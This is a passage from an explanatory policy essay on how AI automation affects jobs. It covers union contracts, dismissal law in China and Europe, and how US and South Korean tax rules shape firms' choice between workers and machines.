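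These studies mostly agree that beginners in exposed occupations face weaker hiring and that experienced workers have so far been safe. They differ on how much of the weakness comes from AI. Nearly all the data cover chatbots. AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, reached many workplaces only in 2026, so the effect could still grow quickly.

### Will systems that need no human win?

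Barnett and colleagues would dispute little in these numbers, because they accept that AI mostly helps workers in the short run. Their claim is about the long run. Someone cleaning a room with a vacuum cleaner or a robotic arm still has to be there, but a robot that cleans by itself needs nobody, so its owner can build a thousand and clean a thousand rooms. They think the same reasoning applies to virtually every job.

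The argument that competition pushes companies to replace workers is strong. Suppose a tool cuts an hour-long job to ten minutes of human supervision. However good the tool becomes, one person can't finish more than six jobs an hour, and at $30 an hour, each job costs $5 in wages. A rival whose system needs no supervision avoids both the cap and the wages. If its machines cost $1 a job, it can undercut any company that keeps a person involved.

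The same kind of arithmetic explains why people are still involved. If a task has 20 steps and an AI system gets each one right 98 percent of the time, it finishes without a mistake only 67 percent of the time (0.98²⁰), so somebody has to check the work. At 99.9 percent per step, it succeeds 98 percent of the time, and for many purposes checking is no longer worth the wages. A system that assists workers is therefore often a better product now than one that replaces them, but this advantage is shrinking as reliability improves.

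Drago bets, without claiming certainty, that AI tools can stay ahead of worker-replacing systems for a long time. He argues that far more individuals would buy a tool than companies would buy a replacement for their staff, so toolmakers can sell more, learn faster and cut costs sooner, as solar manufacturers did. Narrow systems that are superhuman at one problem might also do much of what a general worker-replacing system would do. The learning-curve argument is weaker for AI than for solar panels because toolmakers and companies automating jobs often buy the same underlying model.

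Economists also reply that people would have work even if AI were better at everything, as long as AI time is scarce. Suppose an hour of AI time sells for $500 because drug companies want it, and in that hour AI could do bookkeeping that takes a person ten hours. A person could then get the bookkeeping job by charging up to $50 an hour. But their pay could still fall. If AI time drops to $5 an hour, the same bookkeeper can charge at most 50 cents an hour. Barnett himself, in an earlier article that Drago quotes, put the chance of wages falling below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100.

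Demand for human workers in particular could also keep some wages up. Parents may want a human teacher and fans a human footballer, and the law requires a person to sit as a judge or sign as a doctor. Few people care who cleans an empty room, so the Mechanize example is an easy case for automation. Legislatures can expand or shorten the list of jobs that legally require a person.

For the next ten years, how quickly companies reorganise probably matters at least as much as what AI can do. The share of surveyed Danish companies using AI rose from 15 percent in 2023 to 43 percent in 2025, yet about half of the adopters told the statistics office that it hadn't been profitable so far. Full automation over many decades is a much more open question. Even if someone builds systems that need no human, companies can use them for virtually every job only where legislatures allow it. Barnett and colleagues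 don't treat the distribution of the gains as inevitable. Drago quotes a Mechanize post that expects most people to live well on redistributed income, and points out that governments already redistribute on a huge scale. That redistribution depends on tax and welfare laws, which voters can change.

### What growers did without braceros

The Bracero programme brought Mexican men to American farms on temporary contracts from 1942 until Congress let it expire at the end of 1964. Supporters of ending it expected growers to raise wages for American workers once nearly half a million Mexicans stopped coming.

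The economists Michael Clemens, Ethan Lewis and Hannah Postel later compared states where braceros had done much of the seasonal work with states that had used few or none. Farm wages rose no faster in the states that lost the braceros, and American workers gained no extra jobs there. Growers bought machines instead. Engineers and plant breeders at the University of California had already developed a tomato harvester and a tomato tough enough for it to pick. Machines picked a few percent of California's canning tomatoes in 1964 and nearly all of them by the end of the decade. Growers of crops such as asparagus and strawberries, for which no good machine existed, tended to grow less.

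The harvester existed before immigration law changed, but most growers had little reason to buy it while labour was cheap and plentiful. The change in the law therefore determined when they automated, and public research had determined which crops they could automate. The change also shows how a rule meant to help workers can push employers towards machines. This is an example of directed technical change, which oil prices and carbon taxes also produce in energy. Rules that make hiring people more expensive or difficult could likewise push employers towards AI.

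### Robots in German factories

Germany installed far more industrial robots per worker than the United States in the 1990s and 2000s. In an early version of their paper on German workers between 1994 and 2014, Wolfgang Dauth, Sebastian Findeisen, Jens Suedekum and Nicole Woessner estimated that each robot removed about two manufacturing jobs. That came to roughly 275,000 jobs, close to a quarter of the decline in German manufacturing employment. Local service businesses added about as many jobs as factories lost to robots.

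Factory workers in the industries that bought the most robots were no more likely to be dismissed than other workers, and many moved to a different occupation with the same employer. Factory employment fell because factories hired fewer young people. Productivity rose and labour's share of income fell.

American workers fared worse than German workers. In a separate study, Acemoglu and Restrepo found that one more robot per thousand workers lowered an area's employment rate by about 0.2 percentage points and its wages by about 0.4 percent. German institutions probably explain part of the difference. Works councils, which employees elect, have legal rights over transfers and dismissals, and unions have often accepted lower pay rises in return for job security. But Germany also makes many of the world's robots and exported more of what its factories produced, so the comparison doesn't isolate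 the effect of labour law.

The German pattern closely resembles the one in the payroll data on AI, where existing employees keep their jobs while beginners are shut out. American employers are now producing this pattern under much weaker dismissal rules, so those rules can't be the only cause. In any country, leaving a post empty is usually cheaper than dismissing someone who knows the business.

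### Ports and film studios

A strong union can write limits on automation into its contract. Dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts went on strike for three days in October 2024, largely over pay and automation. The six-year contract they ratified in February 2025 raises wages by about 62 percent, keeps a ban on fully automated terminals and ties new semi-automated cranes to additional union jobs.

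In 1960, the West Coast dockworkers' union agreed to let employers bring in machinery with few restrictions. In return, employers paid about $29 million over five and a half years for early retirement and guaranteed earnings. Fully registered dockworkers could not be laid off, but casual workers had much less protection. Employers still mechanized the docks, but the contract determined how much of the savings went to the workers the machines replaced.

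Hollywood's writers struck for 148 days in 2023 and won a contract that lets studios generate drafts with AI but not treat them as a writer's work. A writer hired to rework an AI draft therefore gets the fee and credit for an original script rather than the lower rate for a rewrite. Actors won a requirement that studios get consent and pay for digital copies of them. Both contracts bind only the companies that signed them, so someone making AI videos outside those companies can ignore them.

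### Can an employer dismiss someone because of AI?

Chinese labour law lets an employer end a contract, with notice and severance, when a "major change in objective circumstances" makes the contract impossible to carry out. Employers have argued that AI is such a change, and judges have rejected that argument. In a Hangzhou case that drew wide attention in spring 2026, a technology company told an employee who checked the quality of AI output that AI could now do the job. It offered another post at 15,000 yuan a month instead of 25,000, and dismissed the employee for refusing. The court ruled the dismissal unlawful because adopting AI was the company's own business decision. Arbitrators in Beijing had reached much the same conclusion in a map-data worker's case, which the city published in December 2025. An employer that dismisses someone unlawfully owes double the normal severance, or may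 have to take the person back.

European courts are less consistent. In November 2025 a court in Rome upheld a company's dismissal of a graphic designer whose colleagues had used AI tools to take over part of the job. The company was in financial trouble and reorganising, and Italian judges don't usually second-guess a genuine reorganisation. French law requires companies to consult their works council before they introduce new technology. In February 2025 a court in Nanterre ordered a company to suspend AI tools it had begun testing before that consultation was complete. German employers must also inform the works council about planned uses of AI. Works councils can use these rights to delay a tool and improve the terms of its use, but they usually can't veto it.

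Chinese employers can still automate the work, but they have to find the employee a reasonable alternative, negotiate or pay more. This moves part of the cost of automation from the worker to the company. Employers can avoid the rule by hiring fewer people or using contractors.

### What protection costs

Protecting jobs can make an economy less productive. David Autor, William Kerr and Adriana Kugler studied American states whose courts made it easier to sue over unfair dismissal. Employers in those states hired and dismissed fewer people, fewer new companies opened, and factories became less efficient at turning labour and capital into output. The factories also bought more equipment per worker, as growers did after 1964. The economists called their findings tentative, partly because employment grew strongly in the same states. Port contracts that limit automation may reduce productivity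 less than they appear to, because the International Transport Forum concluded in 2021 that automated ports were generally no more productive than conventional ones.

Much of the harm falls on young people. Meng and Chen point out that limiting recruitment can protect those who already have jobs while hurting outsiders, and the German, French and West Coast cases all fit this pattern. The harm is greater if junior jobs are where people gain the experience that has protected older workers so far. A company that stops training beginners saves money now and has to find experienced staff elsewhere in ten years, so each company has a reason to leave the training to others.

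Work can also move abroad, some kinds more easily than others. A port can't move, though some of its cargo can go through Canada or Mexico. Bookkeeping, programming and customer service can be done from abroad over the internet. If a country forbade its accounting firms to replace staff with AI, their clients could switch to a foreign firm that uses AI instead of staff, and the country would then lose both the jobs and the business.

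### Which tasks, how fast and at whose expense?

Policy can only delay the automation of many tasks. Once AI does a task well and much more cheaply than people, some company will use it, and companies that sell across borders will mostly have to follow. A country can reserve particular tasks for people, as it does with judging, for as long as it is willing to pay, but doing this for most office work would be very expensive. Even so, AI may not take over virtually all work, because new tasks, the price of computing power and people's preference for dealing with other people could leave a lot for workers to do.

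The speed of displacement is a *single-actor choice* for work that can't leave the country. Ending the Bracero guest-worker programme led growers to adopt the tomato harvester within a few years, and the East Coast port contract bars fully automated terminals until at least 2030. For services that customers can buy from anywhere, one government can slow automation by its own employers but not by foreign competitors, so a lasting slowdown would be a *joint choice*.

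Who bears the loss is a *single-actor choice* almost everywhere. In the worked example with the 30 percent saving, workers lose $48 while the economy gains $22, so the owners of the machines collect an extra $70, before the cost of the machines. A government could tax part of that and spend it on wage insurance, retraining or subsidies for employers who take on beginners, and a union could bargain for a share, as the West Coast dockworkers did. High taxes on mobile companies would drive some of them abroad, which limits how much a small country can collect. Protections for existing employees don't help young people looking for a first job, who have no union and no dismissal to contest.

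## How far does the tax system push firms to replace workers?

When a company decides whether to replace a worker, it compares what the worker and the machine each cost after tax, and the United States taxes wages much more heavily than machines. The company automates when:

(1 + tax on machines) × machine cost < (1 + tax on labour) × wage

Suppose the tax is 30 percent on labour and 5 percent on machines. A worker who takes home $50,000 a year costs the company $65,000, while a machine that does the same work for $60,000 a year before tax costs $63,000. The company saves $2,000 a year by buying the machine, although the machine costs $10,000 more than the worker before tax. At these rates, the company will buy a machine that costs up to about 24 percent more than the worker before tax (1.30 / 1.05 ≈ 1.24). At equal tax rates, it would buy only machines that cost less than the worker.

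The formula assumes that take-home pay stays the same whatever the tax. Employers can often pass part of a payroll tax on to workers as lower pay. When they do, the push towards machines is weaker than the formula implies.

### How large is the gap?

Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, estimated the tax rates that American companies faced. For labour, they added the 15.3 percent payroll tax, which pays for Social Security and Medicare, to an average income tax of about 10 percent. They also counted part of the cost of benefits such as health insurance as a tax, because workers seem to value a dollar of benefits at only about 65 cents. The total was 25.5 percent of what an employer spends on a worker, or 33.5 percent if it includes the welfare payments that people lose when they find work.

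The researchers estimated the tax rate on machines by comparing the return an investment has to earn before tax with the return its investors keep. The difference reflects taxes on company profits, dividends and interest, less the deductions companies can claim. The rate on equipment and software fell from about 20 percent in 2000 to about 10 percent in the 2010s and about 5 percent after the 2017 tax law. The tax rate on labour hardly changed.

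These rates need converting before they go into the formula, because the labour rate is a share of everything an employer spends on a worker, while the machine rate is a share of an investment's return. A labour tax of 25.5 percent leaves the worker with 74.5 percent, so it adds 34 percent to take-home pay. Most of the yearly cost of a machine is wear, and the tax applies only to the return on top of that. A $100,000 machine that loses 13.9 percent of its value a year, the study's average for equipment, costs $13,900 in wear plus perhaps $4,000 in returns to investors. A 10 percent tax adds about $440, or 2.5 percent. The company would therefore buy a machine that costs up to 31 percent more than the worker before tax (1.34 / 1.025). At the 20 percent rate of 2000, the limit would have been 27 percent. On this rough calculation, most of the push towards machines comes from the tax on labour,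 and the cuts in machine taxes added only a little.

Acemoglu and colleagues calculated the tax rates that would make people best off in their model, which were about 18 percent on labour and 27 percent on machines. Labour gets the lower rate because the model assumes that there would be too few jobs even without taxes. Replacing the rates of the 2010s with these would raise employment by 4 percent, or about six million jobs at today's level. Most of that gain seems to come from making labour cheaper in general rather than from reducing automation, since a tax on automation alone would reduce automation by nearly as much but raise employment by only 1.1 percent.

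They also compared the machine tax cuts made between 2000 and the 2010s with other reforms that would have cost the government the same amount. The automation tax in the third row applies only to machines in tasks where people still have an advantage.

| Reform, starting from the rates of 2000 | Change in employment | Cost per extra job |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Machine tax cut from 20 to 10 percent (what happened) | +1.0% | $163,000 |
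| Labour tax cut from 25.5 to 21.1 percent | +3.6% | $46,000 |
| Machine tax cut to 8.6 percent, plus an 11.4 percent automation tax | +2.4% | $67,000 |
| Labour tax cut to 18.2 percent, machine tax raised to 26.7 percent | +5.1% | $32,000 |

The results depend on how much less people save when the government taxes capital more. The model assumes a modest response, based on studies of wealth taxes in Europe. The gains from moving to the best rates roughly halve if the capital market is assumed to be as flawed as the labour market. In *Comments on “Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?”*, Zwick (2020) questioned how the study matches its model to the data and considered it an open question how automation ranks against the other aims of tax policy.

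### First-year write-offs and the 2025 tax law

A company pays tax on its income minus its costs. It deducts wages in the year it pays them, but it normally has to spread the cost of a machine over several years. A first-year write-off lets it deduct the whole cost at once. On a $100,000 machine, at the 21 percent corporate tax rate, the deductions save $21,000 in tax either way. But if the company spreads them evenly over five years, the savings are worth only about $19,100 today, at 5 percent interest. The write-off is therefore worth about $1,900, or 2 percent of the machine's price.

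With a full write-off, the government in effect pays 21 percent of the machine's cost and takes 21 percent of its earnings, so the company's percentage return is the same as with no corporate tax. A company that borrows to buy the machine can usually deduct the interest as well, which turns the tax into a subsidy.

Full write-offs began in their recent form in 2018, but the share of the cost that firms could deduct at once had fallen to 40 percent by 2025 and was due to reach zero in 2027. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which President Trump signed on 4 July 2025, made full write-offs permanent. It also lets companies deduct the cost of domestic research at once, which they had been spreading over five years since 2022. PwC's *Section 174A restores optionality to tax treatment of US research activities* (2025) notes that this includes software development. Companies still have to spread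 the cost of research abroad over 15 years.

The Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025) estimates how the law changed the share of an investment's return that goes to tax. If an investment must earn 5 percent to leave its investors with 4.5 percent after tax, the rate is 10 percent.

| Corporate investment | Before the 2025 law | After it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equipment | 10.8% | 3.3% |
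| Packaged software | 20.2% | 1.8% |
| Custom software | 13.3% | 1.8% |
| Research and development | −28.5% | −47.2% |
| Training specific to the company | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| Commercial and health care buildings | 22.2% | 22.1% |

Research is taxed at a negative rate, partly because of a separate tax credit, so a project earning 4 percent before tax pays its investors about 5.9 percent after tax. The Congressional Research Service uses a different method from Acemoglu and colleagues, so its 3.3 percent rate for equipment isn't directly comparable with their series of 20, 10 and 5 percent.

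AI companies gain from the write-offs for servers and software, and many states also give data centres sales-tax exemptions. A business that subscribes to an AI service already deducts the fees each year, as it does wages, so the new write-offs affect it only through its supplier's prices. The Congressional Research Service expects a fairly small effect overall. It estimates that the write-offs cut the cost of using business capital by 2.3 percent, which would raise investment by about 1.4 percent.

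### Germany and South Korea

The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, calculates how much of the cost of employing an unmarried worker on average pay goes to income tax and social insurance. In 2024 it was about 48 percent in Germany, 30 percent in the United States and 25 percent in South Korea. This means that employing the worker costs about 92 percent more than the worker takes home in Germany, 43 percent more in the United States and 33 percent more in South Korea. The figures somewhat exaggerate the German burden relative to the American one, because German contributions pay for health insurance, while many American employers buy it privately and the OECD doesn't count that as a tax.

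The mix of industries in a country probably affects how much its companies automate more than taxes on labour do. Germany taxes labour more heavily than South Korea, but its factories had fewer robots in 2021. They had 397 for every 10,000 workers, while South Korea's had 1,000, the most in the world, according to figures in Braun (2026), *Essays on the real Effects of Taxation*. Electronics and car factories use the most robots, and both industries are large in South Korea. The South Korean government had also been helping companies pay for robots.

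From 2002, South Korean companies could subtract part of the price of automation equipment from their tax bill. In August 2017 a new government announced that it would reduce this credit, and Yoon (2017) wrote in *Korea takes first step to introduce 'robot tax'* that the move might slow automation. From 2018 the credit fell from 5 to 3 percent of the price for medium-sized companies and from 3 to 1 percent for large ones, but stayed at 7 percent for small ones. The cut is a fairly good natural experiment because the government mainly wanted to reduce inequality and help small companies compete, and wasn't responding to how many robots companies were buying.

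Braun and four co-authors compared South Korean industries with the same industries in Japan. After the cut, the South Korean industries installed about 30 percent fewer robots a year. Within South Korea, industries with more affected companies also reduced installations more. This is a very large response to a change worth 2 percent of a robot's price. In another study that Braun cites, ending a 40 percent first-year write-off, which is worth nearly as much, reduced investment by 17 to 20 percent. The South Korean government was raising other taxes on large companies at the same time, so some may have expected further increases. The difference from Japan also fell just short of statistical significance under one of the two methods.

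The effect on jobs was small, and on average the affected companies didn't employ significantly more people. Those with easier access to money employed about 4 percent more, but their wage bills didn't rise significantly, so the extra workers were probably low-paid. Sales and profits improved at these companies, which suggests that the credit had encouraged them to buy machines that weren't worth the price. Companies that were short of money invested less. The abstract of an earlier version, Holtmann, Braun and colleagues' *Investment effects of a quasi-robot tax*, reports a rise in employment at the affected companies, but the 2026 results clearly support this only for those with easier access to money.

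ITIF (2026) treats the fall in robot installations as a warning that robot taxes could stifle innovation and discourage productive technology. The results fit that reading only for companies short of money.

### What could governments change?

In the simulations, cutting payroll taxes creates far more jobs per dollar than cutting taxes on machines. But payroll taxes fund pensions and health care, so the lost revenue would have to be replaced. Raising the tax on machines to about 27 percent would replace it in the model, if people didn't reduce their saving by more than the model assumes.

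Congress could also go back to slower write-offs. This would raise revenue, but a hospital buying a scanner to help its doctors would pay more, just like a shop buying machines to replace its cashiers. It would also change the relative cost of a worker and a machine by only a couple of percent.

A tax on robots would need a definition of a robot. The International Federation of Robotics counts reprogrammable machines that can move along at least three axes, which includes a welding arm but not a chatbot. Lawmakers have therefore become interested in taxing the tokens that a language model processes. A token tax would cover the chatbot, but it would charge a hospital whose nurses use AI the same rate as a call centre that dismisses its staff. It would also be hard to collect from a company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers, because nobody sells it the tokens. *34 Ways to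 Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists many other options, including fees on data centres and taxes on chips and windfall profits, without recommending any one.

Governments could instead make workers more attractive with tax credits for training. Companies can already deduct training costs immediately, so the corporate tax system treats training about as well as software, as the table shows. A credit would make training more attractive than software, but it would partly pay for training that companies would have provided anyway.

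The American bills of 2026 mostly aim to raise money for displaced workers. By June, Senator Elizabeth Warren was a leading supporter of taxing the AI industry, and Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) described progressive proposals to tax tokens and data centres' energy use. On 7 August Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to tax tokens if AI causes mass unemployment. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the money would pay for housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care. According to CFi.CN's *AI若致大规模失业 美议员提案向AI公司征税* (2026), the rate would start at 2 to 3 percent and rise automatically with unemployment.

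In September Senator Mark Kelly proposed taxing AI and digital advertising at the largest technology companies to fund worker programmes and higher unemployment benefits (Roll Call, *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'*, 2026). CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026) reports that Senator Ron Wyden wants to double the duration of unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumps. Both senators are Democrats, and any bills that haven't passed will lapse when this Congress ends in early January.

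A token tax of 3 percent would hardly affect anyone's decision to automate. If a person does a job for $5 and AI does it for $1, the tax adds 3 cents to the cost of using AI. It would have to exceed 400 percent to make the person cheaper. Casar's tax is better suited to raising money after workers have lost their jobs than to keeping them employed.

### The case against taxing machines

Opponents of taxing machines argue that workers would pay for much of the tax, because machines make workers more productive and discouraging investment would lower wages in the long run. Some evidence supports this. Acemoglu and colleagues cite an estimate that American workers bear 35 percent of the effect of changes in corporate tax. Another study they cite found that counties whose businesses benefited a lot from first-year write-offs ended up with 2 percent more jobs than counties that benefited little,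 but no difference in wages. Some of those jobs may have moved from other counties. The finding is consistent with their simulations, in which tax cuts for machines create jobs at a high cost.

Supporters of the 2025 law also point to growth. In *One Big Beautiful Bill Act Tax Policies*, Watson, Li and colleagues estimate that the law will make the economy 0.7 percent larger in the long run. They had estimated 1.2 percent before finding an error in their model.

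Castro and Kim (2026) accept in *Bad Taxes Would Slow AI Innovation* that governments may need more money for welfare and retraining. They think the debate should be about taxes on capital gains, corporate profits or consumption, because a tax on AI use slows its adoption. The distinction is useful because a tax on unusually high profits takes a share of the gains from AI with little effect on whether a company uses a person or a machine for a given task.

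AI services are also easy to buy from abroad. A government could collect the tax from the customer, as many already do with sales taxes on foreign digital services. But if a foreign firm uses AI to answer a company's phones and bills it for customer service, the tax office may never learn that AI was involved. Lower payroll taxes don't have this problem, because they make local workers cheaper relative to machines in any country.

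### How long would equal taxes delay automation?

A government can decide on its own how large a gap to leave between its taxes on labour and its taxes on machines. The US Congress widened that gap in 2017 and 2025, and South Korea cut its automation tax credit without waiting for other countries.

Closing the tax gap between workers and machines would delay automation for longer if machines get cheaper slowly. In the opening example, the tax system leads a company to buy a machine that costs 24 percent more than the worker. With equal taxes, the company would wait until the machine cost no more than the worker. That would take about seven years if the machine's price fell by 3 percent a year, but less than four months if the cost of doing the task with AI halved every year.

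Equal taxes on workers and machines would therefore delay automation only briefly where AI is quickly becoming cheaper, as it is for much office work, so the verdict there is *delay only*. They could matter much more for warehouse and factory robots, whose prices fall slowly. Lower payroll taxes could also raise employment in jobs that are not close to being automated, which may be a better reason to cut those taxes.
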